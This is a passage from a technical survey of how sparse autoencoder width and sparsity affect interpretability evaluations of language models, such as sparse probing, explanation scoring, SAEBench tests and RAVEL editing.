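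Although sparse probing scores fall in a narrow range, they do depend on what the model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues also trained SAEs on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights. These SAEs did about as well on sparse probing as individual entries of the residual stream, or worse, while SAEs for the trained model did much better. But the test's concepts are mostly common ones that even a narrow SAE may cover, so small effects of width are hard to separate from noise.

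### Gemma Scope from 16k to 1M latents

Vafaii and colleagues report scores for individual Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, so widths can be compared at the same L0. They use 113 tasks and read the latents only at the last token of each text, so splitting is less likely to go unnoticed. The L0 values don't match exactly across widths, so the accuracies in this table are interpolated between the closest L0 values on a logarithmic scale.

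| Width | One latent, L0 = 22 | One latent, L0 = 70 | One latent, L0 = 200 | Five latents, L0 = 22 | Five latents, L0 = 70 | Five latents, L0 = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 73.4% | 76.0% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 80.1% | 81.3% |
| 32k | 73.8% | 76.0% | 77.0% | 77.6% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| 65k | 73.7% | 76.4% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 79.8% | 81.3% |
| 131k | 73.0% | 75.6% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
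| 262k | 72.5% | 75.2% | 77.1% | 76.7% | 79.2% | 80.9% |
| 524k | 71.3% | 75.4% | 77.2% | 74.5% | 79.0% | 80.9% |
| 1M | 71.2% | 74.9% | 77.8% | 74.9% | 78.6% | 80.9% |

The effect of width depends on L0. As width grows from 16k to 1M latents, accuracy falls by 2 to 3 points at an L0 of 22 and by 1 to 1.5 points at an L0 of 70. At an L0 of 200, the one-latent score rises by about 1 point and the five-latent score stays close to 81%. L0 matters more than width. Raising it from 22 to 200 adds 6.6 points to the one-latent score at 1M latents.

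Each score comes from a single SAE, so small differences mean little. When Vafaii and colleagues trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs five times each, the standard deviation of the one-latent score was 0.1 to 0.4 points. The fall at low L0 is several times larger than that, but the rise at an L0 of 200 is less certain. Training also differed between widths, with 4 billion tokens at 16k, 8 billion from 32k to 524k, and 16 billion at 1M. The wide SAEs did worse at low L0 despite the extra training. However, tokens increased only fourfold from 16k to 1M while width increased 64-fold, so the average latent had fewer activations to learn from.

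The decline at low L0 remains with five latents, so splitting each concept into a handful of parts can't fully explain it. Splitting into many parts would fit better, because going from four parts to eight, for example, would reduce accuracy more with five latents than with one. Absorption could also contribute. A wide SAE with only 22 active latents may use them all on specific properties of the last token, leaving none for the general concept. A higher L0 leaves room for both, which would explain why the decline disappears there. The accuracies alone can't separate these explanations.

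The small rise at high L0, by contrast, appears only with one latent. The SAEs that Vafaii and colleagues trained themselves, on 50 million tokens at every width, show a similar pattern. For Matryoshka SAEs with a target L0 of 200, accuracy with one latent rose from 76.8% at a width of 16k to 77.4% at 524k. With five latents, it rose from 81.0% to 81.3%, which is within the usual variation between runs.

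The advantage of BeFOND, the researchers' own design, also depends largely on using one latent. Its one-latent accuracy rose from 77.1% at 16k to 78.9% at 524k, but its five-latent accuracy rose only from 81.2% to 81.7%, close to the 81.4% that a BatchTopK SAE reached with five latents at 524k. Widening BeFOND therefore seems to concentrate more of a concept in a single latent, while a small group of latents stays about as informative as before. The researchers also changed several of BeFOND's settings between widths, so width may not account for the whole gain.

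A wider dictionary can also lower accuracy both with one latent and with five. Vafaii and colleagues tested another method that finds its active latents over several rounds but learns its dictionary with a conventional optimiser. As the dictionary grew from 16k to 524k latents, accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1% with one latent and from 80.1% to 78.6% with five. They trained these SAEs, like their others, on the same number of tokens at every width, so the direction of the trend depends on the training method as well as on L0.

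### Comparison with ordinary probes

Even when a concept is easy to find in an SAE, it can be easier to find without one. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs help people build better classifiers. The researchers collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, ungrammatical sentences or the names of basketball players. Most of the work used Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

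For each dataset, they took activations at the last token of each of up to 1,024 training texts and selected the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. They then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on those latents. They measured AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive text higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

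Before the main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes on different numbers of latents from every available SAE at that layer. Averaged over datasets, L0 and the number of latents used, width made almost no difference, though narrower SAEs did slightly better. Probes improved with a higher L0 and with more latents. For an SAE with 131k latents, scores on almost all datasets kept rising as the number used in the probe went from 1 to 512.

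The flat average agrees with the SAEBench results, but it could hide opposite trends at different L0 values. In the Gemma 2 2B scores, extra width hurts at low L0 and slightly helps the one-latent score at high L0, so averaging over L0 would partly cancel these effects. Width may therefore still matter for a particular SAE even when its average effect is weak.

For the main comparison, the researchers used SAEs with 16k, 131k and 1M latents, each at the highest L0 available, and built probes from 16 or 128 latents. They compared these with five ordinary methods that work on the activations directly, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the method that did best on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the ordinary methods and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two results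 shows how much adding SAE probes changes test AUC when the method is chosen without seeing the test results.

With enough balanced training data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. The SAE probes also didn't meaningfully improve performance when training examples were scarce or one class was much more common than the other. When some of the training labels were corrupted, one SAE probe compared directly with logistic regression did worse on average. A single SAE with 128k latents for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave no consistent advantage either.

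The probes could use up to 128 latents, and the available SAE widths included 1M latents, so the result does not depend on using a single latent or a narrow SAE. But it is mainly evidence about how useful SAEs are as classifiers. An SAE could have a clear latent for a concept and still lose to a probe that can use the whole activation.

Pooling changed the results much more than width did. On 60 of the datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced each latent's value at the last token with its highest value anywhere in the text. The share of datasets on which an SAE probe beat the ordinary last-token methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary methods could also use the whole text, through a probe that learns which tokens to weight most, so much of the apparent advantage came from giving the SAE probe more text.

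### When the best latent is the wrong one

A latent with a high score predicts the labels on the test texts, but it may represent something narrower than the concept. In the SAE with 131k latents, Kantamneni and colleagues found one that identified English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly. When they translated the sentences into French, the latent's AUC fell to 0.64 because it did not fire on the French phrase. More generally, SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression on test texts that differed from the training texts.

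The latent may also respond to something unrelated to the concept that happens to correlate with the labels. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, one latent reached an AUC of 0.82 but fired mainly on punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Ordinary logistic regression picked up the same cue, so the problem is not specific to SAEs. But a wider SAE has more latents that could match such a cue by chance, so a better one-latent score does not always mean a better latent for the concept.

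Wrong labels can instead make a good latent look poor. In the SAE with 1M latents, one latent appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences but had an AUC of only 0.76 on CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. Many of its apparent mistakes were sentences such as "He will can go", which CoLA labels as grammatical. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the disputed sentences, the latent matched the majority more often than either logistic regression or a probe with 128 latents, both of which were trained on the faulty labels.

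## Precision and recall of explanations of latents

Autointerpretability generates an explanation of a latent and measures how well the explanation predicts where the latent fires. Unlike sparse probing, which starts with a concept and looks for a latent that matches it, autointerpretability needs no labels, so it can cover latents for concepts that nobody thought to test.

An explanation of a latent predicts where the latent will fire. Its precision is the fraction of predicted firings that occur, and its recall is the fraction of actual firings that it predicts. In the spelling tests, the latent was the predictor, and it predicted a letter. If the S latent doesn't fire on "short", this lowers the latent's recall as a letter detector, but it lowers the precision of the explanation "words that start with S".

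### Explanations that are too broad

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the first widely used method for generating and scoring explanations of single neurons. A language model reads texts on which a neuron fires strongly and writes an explanation. A model then uses that explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of other texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. To save money, researchers usually test on a mixture of random texts and the texts that activate the neuron most strongly.

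Gao and colleagues argue that this score depends too much on recall. They cite a latent from that work that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which the explanation "stop" still scores well. Suppose a text contains "stop" 1,000 times, 100 of them after "don't" or "can't". The explanation predicts all 100 real activations, so its recall is 100%, but it also predicts 900 false ones, so its precision is only 10%. These false predictions rarely affect the score, because the strongest activating texts all contain one of the full phrases and random texts seldom contain "stop" at all.

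Gao and colleagues expect this error to get worse as SAEs get wider, because a more specific latent has more explanations that cover it but are too broad. For example, "stop", "don't stop" and "song titles" are all too broad for a latent that represents "don't stop" in song titles.

### Explanations made of token patterns

Measuring precision directly means checking an explanation against large amounts of text, which Gao and colleagues considered too expensive with GPT-4. They used an improved version of Neuron to Graph (N2G) instead, a method whose explanations are short token patterns that a program can match cheaply. It works as follows:

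1. Take up to 16 texts in which the latent fires, each ending at the token where it does.
2. Remove tokens from the start of each text to find the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half its original strength or more.
3. Replace tokens in that ending with a padding token, one position at a time. If the latent still fires, the position becomes a wildcard.
4. Add padding at the beginning to check whether the pattern depends on its position in the text.
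5. Measure recall on up to 16 other texts in which the latent fires, and precision on places that match the patterns.

For a latent that fires on "don't stop", step 2 keeps "don't" because the latent does not fire on "stop" alone. The resulting pattern is precise, but it doesn't cover "can't stop" unless one of the 16 texts contains it. Precision and recall can therefore differ a lot. Gao and colleagues show one latent whose N2G explanation has a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56. For another latent, N2G found no useful pattern, and its explanation has a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05.

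On a grid of TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small, precision and recall generally improved as the total number of latents (n) rose and the number active per token (k) fell. The main exception was the SAE with 2,048 latents and a k of 512, whose latents were also easy to explain. Each of them fires on a quarter of all tokens on average, so an explanation that matches every token would have full recall and an average precision of 25% without describing anything. With 32,768 latents and a k of 32, the same explanation would have an average precision of only 0.1%. Guessing gets harder as latents become rarer, so easier guessing does not explain the improvement with width in the rest of the grid.

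The improvement could still come largely from feature splitting. Suppose a latent fires on 100 equally common words. Sixteen random examples contain about 15 of them, so an N2G explanation that lists the words in those examples has a recall of about 15%. If a wider SAE splits this latent into 20 latents that each fire on five of the words, 16 examples of each are enough to raise recall to about 97%. Precision is 100% in both cases. The new latents are easier to describe with patterns, even if the original one represented a clear concept, such as "animal".

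Differences between layers also suggest that N2G favours simple latents. With n and k fixed, Gao and colleagues found that latents in earlier layers had better N2G explanations, while those in later layers had better probe loss. Earlier layers stay closer to individual tokens, which N2G describes well. A latent for a topic or tone may have a clear meaning that no short list of patterns captures.

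The SAE's design also affects the scores. At the same width and a similar L0, N2G explanations had more than 1.5 times the recall for TopK SAEs as for L1 SAEs, and more than 0.9 times the precision. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference in recall to weak, spurious activations, which TopK sets to zero. In an L1 SAE, a latent for "don't stop" may also activate weakly on unrelated words. Recall counts every activation equally, however weak, so these activations lower the recall of a good explanation.

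### Running the model on explanations

Gao and colleagues also combined precision and recall in a test that takes the strength of activations into account. They replaced every latent's activation with the value that its N2G explanation predicts, decoded the result, put it into GPT-2 and measured how well the model predicted text. If s is the explanation's output and a is the latent's actual activation, they multiply s by

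E[sa] / E[s²]

which is the factor that minimises the squared error. If s is 1 where the patterns match and 0 elsewhere, the factor is the latent's average activation over all matches. An explanation with a precision of 10%, for a latent that fires with a strength of 5, therefore adds 0.5 at every match. That is far too little in the real cases and too much in the false ones. Low recall does damage as well, because the latent's contribution is missing wherever the patterns fail to match.

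Larger and sparser SAEs gave better predictions. Wider SAEs also reconstruct better, which could account for part of their advantage. But a lower k makes reconstruction worse, so the advantage of sparser SAEs must come from their explanations. Errors on latents that fire often and strongly hurt the predictions most, so many rare, easily described latents cannot dominate the result. The test is therefore better evidence of an improvement with width than average precision or recall.

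Absolute performance was poor, though. With the best SAE, GPT-2 outperformed a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it, but Gao and colleagues note that most of the SAE's original reconstruction remained unexplained.

They also scored explanations written by a language model, using 400 random latents from each SAE on the grid. These scores showed no clear trend with n or k, and only partly reflected the exceptional region at high k. The clear improvement on this grid therefore applies only to token-pattern explanations.

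### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, developed cheaper ways to score ordinary-language explanations by treating each one as a yes-or-no classifier. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and a short text and judges whether the latent fires anywhere in the text. In fuzzing, the model sees a text with some tokens marked and judges whether the explanation fits those tokens. Each test costs at most a fifth as much as predicting an activation for every token.

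An explanation can score well on fuzzing but poorly on detection. One latent fires on the verb in phrases such as "This is needed because", and its explanation describes verbs that link a subject to more information. The explanation scored 0.90 on fuzzing because the marked verbs fit the description. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because almost any text contains such a verb and the explanation doesn't specify the contexts in which the latent fires.

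For their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues scored each latent on 100 texts that activate it and 100 random texts that do not. The activating texts came equally from ten bands of activation strength. The table gives median accuracy for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, with the interquartile range in brackets.

| Explanations tested | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with 16k latents | 0.73 (0.63–0.83) | 0.70 (0.59–0.79) |
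| SAE with 131k latents | 0.76 (0.67–0.86) | 0.74 (0.63–0.85) |
| Random explanations | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |

The wider SAE scores 3 to 4 points higher, a small gap compared with the spread among latents. The SAEs also differ in L0, the average number of active latents. At layer 24, for example, L0 is 34 for the narrower SAE and 55 for the wider one.

The scores may also exclude a larger share of the wider SAE's latents. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 30% of the wider SAE's latents fired no more than 200 times, compared with about 10% in the narrower SAE. Writing an explanation requires 40 activating texts and testing it requires 100 more, so the rarest latents cannot go through the full procedure. If those latents are also the hardest to explain, the wider SAE's median score is too high.

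The choice of texts used to write the explanation matters about as much as this difference in width. When Paulo and colleagues showed the language model only the strongest activating texts, median fuzzing accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.73. For one latent, the strongest texts led to an explanation about buffers that separate or protect things. Texts from the whole range of activations included "buff" and "Buffy", on which the latent also fires, and led to a broader explanation that raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, a random sample of activating texts obscured the pattern and led to a vague explanation about prepositions and articles, with a detection accuracy of 0.54, while the strongest texts led to one about food, with an accuracy of 0.89.

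A low score for an explanation can mean that the latent is incoherent or only that the explanation is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by scoring latents directly from their activating texts. One of its methods, intruder detection, tests whether an evaluator can pick out the one text that doesn't activate the latent from several that do.

### SAEBench's detection test

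The broadest evidence on width comes from SAEBench, where Karvonen and colleagues use a version of detection. They apply it to 1,000 randomly chosen live latents from each SAE, with activations from 2 million tokens of text. The language model GPT-4o-mini writes the explanations and makes the predictions. According to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), it writes each explanation from 15 texts: 10 with the strongest activations and 5 drawn with a probability proportional to activation strength. It then receives the explanation and 14 new texts in random order:

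- 10 random texts
- 2 texts with the strongest activations
- 2 texts drawn in proportion to activation strength

The model lists the texts in which it predicts the latent will fire, and the score is its accuracy over all 14. If none of the random texts activates the latent, an empty list scores 10 out of 14, or 71%. The useful range is therefore only from 71% to 100%, and each mistake lowers the score by about 7 percentage points.

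In the SAEBench suite, average scores for SAEs with an L0 between 40 and 200 generally rose from 4k to 16k to 65k latents in all seven SAE designs. Longer training of the wider SAEs can't explain this rise, because all the SAEs were trained on the same amount of data. In Gemma Scope, scores rose consistently from 16k to 1M latents in both models. The trend is as consistent as the trend in loss recovered, and it appears in many of the same SAEs in which absorption got worse.

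### What random texts fail to test

A rising score does not necessarily mean that explanations are getting more accurate, because the ten random texts are a very weak test of precision. Suppose a latent fires in 0.2% of texts, and its explanation matches 1% of texts, including all of those in which the latent fires. The explanation's precision is then 20%.

On the SAEBench test, the model would correctly identify all four activating texts. The explanation matches only about 0.8% of texts in which the latent does not fire, so the expected number of mistakes on the ten random texts is 0.08. Expected accuracy is 13.92 out of 14, or 99.4%. About 92% of the time, the ten random texts would contain no false match, and the explanation would get a perfect score.

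The problem also grows as latents get rarer. In the table below, every explanation has full recall and matches five times as many texts as it should:

| Texts in which the latent fires | Texts the explanation matches | Precision | Expected accuracy on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20% | 85.0% |
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 97.1% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 20% | 99.4% |
| 0.04% | 0.2% | 20% | 99.9% |

The score rises by 15 points even though the explanations are equally imprecise. Widening an SAE at a fixed L0 has this effect on the average latent because it makes the latent fire less often. With an L0 of 80, the average latent in an SAE with 16k latents fires in about one in ten of SAEBench's 21-token texts, and the average latent in an SAE with 1M latents fires in about one in 600. Part of the rise in score with width should therefore occur even if explanations are no more precise. Nobody has measured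 how large that part is.

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own tests. Most latents fire on less than 0.1% of the data, so random texts rarely contain the same word in a different context. Such texts therefore can't show whether a latent responds to "stop" in general or only after "don't". For harder negative examples, they suggest using texts that activate latents with similar decoder directions. In earlier work they cite, many explanations could not distinguish a latent from its close neighbours.

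With harder negatives of this kind, the test would become more difficult as the SAE got wider, because feature splitting gives latents closer neighbours. The explanation "dogs" might separate a latent from its nearest neighbour in a narrow SAE, "cats", but not from its nearest neighbour in a wide one, "labradors". To compare precision fairly across widths, researchers would instead sample from the texts that each explanation matches and count how many activate the latent, as Gao and colleagues did with N2G.

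Cost is the main obstacle to measuring the precision of explanations in ordinary language. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection scoring with Llama 70B costs $588 for 100,000 latents, using 100 texts per latent. If an explanation matches 1% of texts, finding 100 matches means scoring about 10,000 texts, at a cost of about $0.59 per latent. Testing 1,000 latents would cost about $590 per SAE and over $100,000 for the whole SAEBench suite. The cost would be ten times higher for explanations that match only 0.1% of texts, so precision is most expensive to measure in the widest SAEs.

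Hard cases take less effort to write than to find in existing text. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), an AI agent proposes competing explanations and tests them on prompts designed to tell them apart. For the "don't stop" latent, a good control would be a sentence about a bus stop. On Gemma 2 models, this process produced better explanations than a single attempt did. Because the agent looks for likely errors directly, the test does not depend on a rare false match turning up by chance.

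### Scores that do not depend on the explanation

Some tests also contain accidental clues to the right answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing results on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in texts that activate a latent and 3.6 in texts that do not. A rule that only counts the marks, given the number used in the non-activating texts, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on activating and non-activating texts) of 0.969. The language models that read the explanations reached 0.838. Current versions of the software that Paulo and colleagues released contain a similar clue.

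These results make the absolute level of a fuzzing score hard to interpret, but they don't show that comparisons between SAEs are wrong. When Chen removed the clue, one language model's scores did not change, and neither did the only published difference between dictionaries that Chen could rescore. The explanations are also informative. On ordinary text without such clues, predictions from the correct explanations correlated with the latents' activations at 0.33 on average, compared with 0.01 for shuffled explanations. SAEBench shows the test texts without marks, so this flaw cannot explain its trend with width.

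Comparisons between studies are less reliable than comparisons within one. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that choices in the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in autointerpretability scores. A 16k SAE from one study and a 1M SAE from another could therefore score differently for reasons unrelated to width. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by using one scoring procedure throughout.

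### Averaging over latents

Even with perfect measurements of precision and recall, an average over latents can rise while the explanations of general latents get worse. Suppose a narrow SAE has 100 latents for general concepts, with an average score of 85%. A wider SAE keeps them, but absorption leaves gaps that their explanations do not mention, and their average falls to 80%. The wider SAE also has 300 new latents for specific words and phrases, which are easy to describe and average 95%. Its overall average is

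(100 × 80% + 300 × 95%) / 400 = 91.25%

The unweighted average has risen by more than 6 points, even though every latent the two SAEs share may have become harder to explain. If each general latent fires ten times as often as a specific one, an average weighted by how often each latent fires would fall from 85% to about 83.5%. The unweighted average describes a latent picked at random from the dictionary, while the weighted average describes a latent active on a typical token.

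Sampling makes changes in general latents even harder to notice. If an SAE has 500 general latents at every width, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 122 of them at 4k latents, 8 at 65k and fewer than one at 1M. At the largest widths, the average score depends almost entirely on specific latents.

Detection also misses some of the gaps that absorption leaves. If the explanation is "words that start with S", a text containing both "snake" and "short" counts as a correct prediction because the latent fires on "snake", even though it doesn't fire on "short". The error shows up only in texts where the latent fires on none of the S words. Fuzzing could reveal it by marking "short" alone, but only if the test includes that word.

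None of these scores measures coverage, either. An SAE with a perfectly explained latent for every breed of dog would have an excellent average even if it had none for dogs in general. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports a related trade-off in SAEBench's data, a correlation of −0.66 across SAEs between completeness and monosemanticity (the degree to which each latent has a single meaning). The correlation was −0.88 among SAEs with 4k latents, so differences in width cannot be the only cause. L0 is a likely cause, because having more active latents improves reconstruction but often makes individual latents harder to interpret.

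## Effects of removing or editing latents

Probes and explanations show when a latent fires, but not how it affects the model's output. Researchers measure that effect by setting latents to zero or changing their values. A wider SAE could do better on such tests because its latents are more specific, or worse because a concept that one latent represents in a narrower SAE is split across many. When Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope, they wrote that it was unclear whether this feature splitting makes SAEs more or less useful. The answer depends largely on how many latents a test lets the user change, and on whether it zeroes them or gives them new values.

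### How many output scores one latent changes

If a language model's computations are sparse, each of its features might affect only a few of its outputs. Gao and colleagues based a measure on this hypothesis, ablation sparsity, and applied it to their grid of TopK SAEs for GPT-2 small. It takes five steps:

1. Set one active latent to zero at one token and run the rest of the model.
2. Record how much the score of every token in the vocabulary changes, at that position and the ones after it, for 16 positions in all.
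3. At each position, subtract the median change. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the model's probabilities as they were, so a shift common to all tokens should not count.
4. Join the changes into one list d and compute the squared ratio of its L1 norm to its L2 norm, (Σ|dᵢ|)² / Σdᵢ².
5. Divide by the length of the list, which is the vocabulary size times 16.

Step 4 gives an effective number of affected scores. If m scores change by the same amount c and the rest do not change, the result is

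(mc)² / (mc²) = m

The final figure is a fraction between 0 and 1, and lower means sparser. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the list has about 804,000 entries.

The amount c cancels out, so the measure ignores the size of the effect. A latent that changes ten scores by 5 gets the same value as one that changes ten scores by 0.001, although removing the second would make no practical difference. Many tiny changes can also outweigh a large one. If one score changes by 10 and a thousand others change by 0.1 each, the effective number is 110, even though a person reading the output would notice only the large change.

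Gao and colleagues found values of 10% to 14% for SAE latents. Zeroing single entries of the residual stream gave about 60%, close to the 64% expected for a list of random numbers. Latents therefore have much sparser effects than raw entries, but a value of 10% is still equivalent to 80,000 equal changes. An effect confined to a single position could have a value of at most 1/16, or about 6%, so the effects of at least some latents must extend over several tokens.

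Gao and colleagues found that the effects of removing a latent generally became sparser as the total number of latents rose, and they report no reversal of this trend. The effects also became sparser as k, the number of latents active per token, rose, but that trend reversed at k = 512.

Part of the improvement with width may come from general latents splitting into more specific ones. A latent for French text should affect the scores of thousands of French words, so its effects are dense for a good reason. If a wider SAE replaces it with latents for particular French phrases, the average effect becomes sparser, but the general latent is lost. Comparing latents for the same concept at several widths, instead of averaging over the whole dictionary, would test this.

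Karvonen and colleagues list ablation sparsity among earlier measures but do not include it in SAEBench. Their suite of autoencoders with 4k to 65k latents therefore adds no evidence on whether the GPT-2 trend in ablation sparsity holds in a larger model or in designs other than TopK.

### Removing one concept and keeping another

SAEBench has two tests that zero a group of latents and check whether this removes one concept and leaves others in place. One of them, spurious correlation removal (SCR), starts with a deliberately biased classifier. For example, Karvonen and colleagues train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses using short biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. The classifier learns gender along with profession, so it makes mistakes on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

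They then train a separate probe for gender, zero the latents that contribute most to it, and run the biased classifier on the balanced set again. Let A₀ be its accuracy before the latents are zeroed, A₁ its accuracy afterwards, and A* the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. The score is

SCR = (A₁ − A₀) / (A* − A₀)

Suppose the biased classifier gets 65% of the balanced set right, zeroing 20 latents raises this to 77%, and the directly trained classifier reaches 95%. The SCR score is 0.4, because zeroing the latents closes 12 points of the 30-point gap. If the 20 latents also carry information about profession, accuracy may not rise, and the score can be negative. The full test uses four pairs of professions and four pairs of Amazon product categories. For the product pairs, the unwanted signal is the sentiment of the review.

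Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. It trains one probe for each of several classes, such as accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers, and finds the latents that contribute most to each probe. Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and Aᵢⱼ its accuracy after zeroing the latents for class i. Then

TPP = average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) where i = j, minus average of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) where i ≠ j

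Karvonen and colleagues print the differences in the opposite order, which would make the score negative when isolation is good. If zeroing each profession's latents lowers its own probe's accuracy by 20 points and that of the other four by 2 points on average, the score is 0.18. A low score can mean either that the accuracy of a class's own probe barely fell, because other latents also carry the class, or that the accuracy of the other probes fell too.

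Splitting and absorption both make it harder to remove a concept by zeroing its latent, because the user also has to zero every more specific latent that carries part of the concept's direction.

After zeroing the latents, SAEBench adds the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the activation, so that nothing changes except the chosen latents. That error contains any part of a concept that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and zeroing latents cannot remove that part. This should help wider SAEs, because they have a smaller error and so zeroing their latents can affect more of the activation.

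### SCR and TPP at different widths

Karvonen and colleagues zeroed the same number of latents at each width in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. In most SAE designs, spurious correlation removal (SCR) scores generally fell as width grew. The size of the change from 16k to 65k latents varied with L0.

Matryoshka SAEs, whose nested training protects general latents, generally improved instead. In the main text of *SAEBench*, Karvonen and colleagues call this the only design that improves with width on such tests, but they report in an appendix caption that SCR also rose from 16k to 65k for the L1 design. The L1 design improved from a poor starting point, since its SCR scores were the lowest of all the designs and those of Matryoshka SAEs were the highest. L1 SAEs also had the most absorption, and it got worse with width even as their SCR scores rose, so more absorption does not always mean a lower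 SCR score.

Bussmann and colleagues found that, at 65k latents, Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better than all six other designs on SCR and TPP, as they had on absorption.

The Gemma Scope SAEs extend the comparison to 1M latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that SCR and TPP scores declined at the larger widths in both Gemma 2 models. These SAEs do not use nested training, so the decline fits the pattern in the smaller suite. The first-letter editing experiment also worked better with 16k latents than with 65k.

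TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400, far above the usual range, while SCR scores were best at moderate values. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that when few latents can fire, each has to combine several concepts, which would make individual concepts harder to isolate. This explanation fits TPP better than SCR, although both tests zero latents and measure the effect with a probe.

An SAE can also score high on TPP without having found anything the model learned. The SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on a copy of Pythia-1B with random weights had higher TPP scores than those for the trained model, though the trained model's SAEs did much better on SCR. The researchers caution that the two models' TPP scores are not comparable, because probes on the random copy were less accurate to begin with. That difference in probe accuracy does not affect comparisons between widths on one model.

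### Is the budget of latents too small?

SCR zeroes the same number of latents at every width. Twenty latents make up 0.12% of a dictionary of 16,384 but 0.03% of one with 65,536. A wider SAE with equally good latents might therefore score lower because the edit is smaller.

However, the share of the dictionary says little about the size of the edit. At the same L0, both SAEs rebuild each token from the same number of active latents, and most of the dictionary is silent on any given text. How much the edit removes depends on how much of the concept the chosen latents carry. Suppose 20 latents carry equal parts of the gender signal in the narrower SAE and 80 do in the wider one:

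| Latents zeroed | Gender removed, narrower SAE | Gender removed, wider SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 6% |
| 20 | 100% | 25% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% |

In this example, the wider SAE catches up once the budget reaches 80. If it still scored lower at 100 or 500, the reason would have to be poor isolation, meaning that zeroing the latents removed information about profession as well as gender.

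Karvonen and colleagues compared SCR at 16k and 65k latents when zeroing 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 500 latents. They report that all designs without nested training, except the L1 design, still did worse at the larger width. They conclude that the number of latents zeroed does not explain the lower scores, and that splitting or absorption may have made the concepts harder to isolate.

The sweep weakens the objection but does not rule it out. A wide SAE could spread gender over more than 500 latents, with separate ones for pronouns, first names, titles and family words. In that case, no budget in the sweep would be large enough. The largest budget would be the most informative, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The differences between designs were consistent for budgets of 5 to 50 latents but not at 500. Both tests also did poorly in a later audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*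 (Chanin, 2026), where their scores at 500 latents fell as SAEs trained for longer.

In their check, Karvonen and colleagues compare SAEs with equal numbers of latents zeroed. A direct test of the objection would zero four times as many latents in the wider SAE, for instance 5 at 16k and 20 at 65k. If the wider SAE then did as well as the narrower one, its problem would be that concepts take more latents, not that those latents also represent other concepts.

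The distinction doesn't matter to someone who removes a bias by hand. They have to find each latent, read its examples and decide whether to zero it, so the work depends on the number of latents, not their share of the dictionary. This is why Karvonen and colleagues use 20 latents as their standard limit. If zeroing 20 latents removes less of an unwanted signal in a wider SAE, that person is worse off whichever explanation is right. An automated method that can zero hundreds of latents with no extra work would do worse only if isolation is the problem.

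### Changing one fact about a subject

RAVEL edits a model's activations as it runs and measures the effect on its output. For example, one edit is meant to make Gemma 2 2B place Paris in Japan while still completing a sentence about the city's language with "French". RAVEL encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" with the SAE, copies the values of selected latents from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and inserts it into the model. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, and the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same. The disentanglement score is their average.

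*RAVEL* (2024), the paper that introduced the test, used only one SAE width, 16,384 latents. Vafaii and colleagues later tested their own SAEs for Gemma 2 2B at four widths, with five training runs per width. The table gives disentanglement scores at the better of the L0 values they tried.

| Design | 16k | 65k | 131k | 524k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.751 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 0.731 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.743 |

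The BatchTopK score rose by 0.022 from 16k to 131k latents and then levelled off. This rise was well beyond the standard deviation between runs, which was 0.002 to 0.005. Most of it came from the cause score, which rose from 0.692 to 0.720, while isolation rose from 0.767 to 0.782. The Matryoshka score rose about half as much. BeFOND improved from 0.786 to 0.827 between 16k and 524k latents, but some settings again changed between widths. A supervised method that Karvonen and colleagues used as an upper reference reached 0.87.

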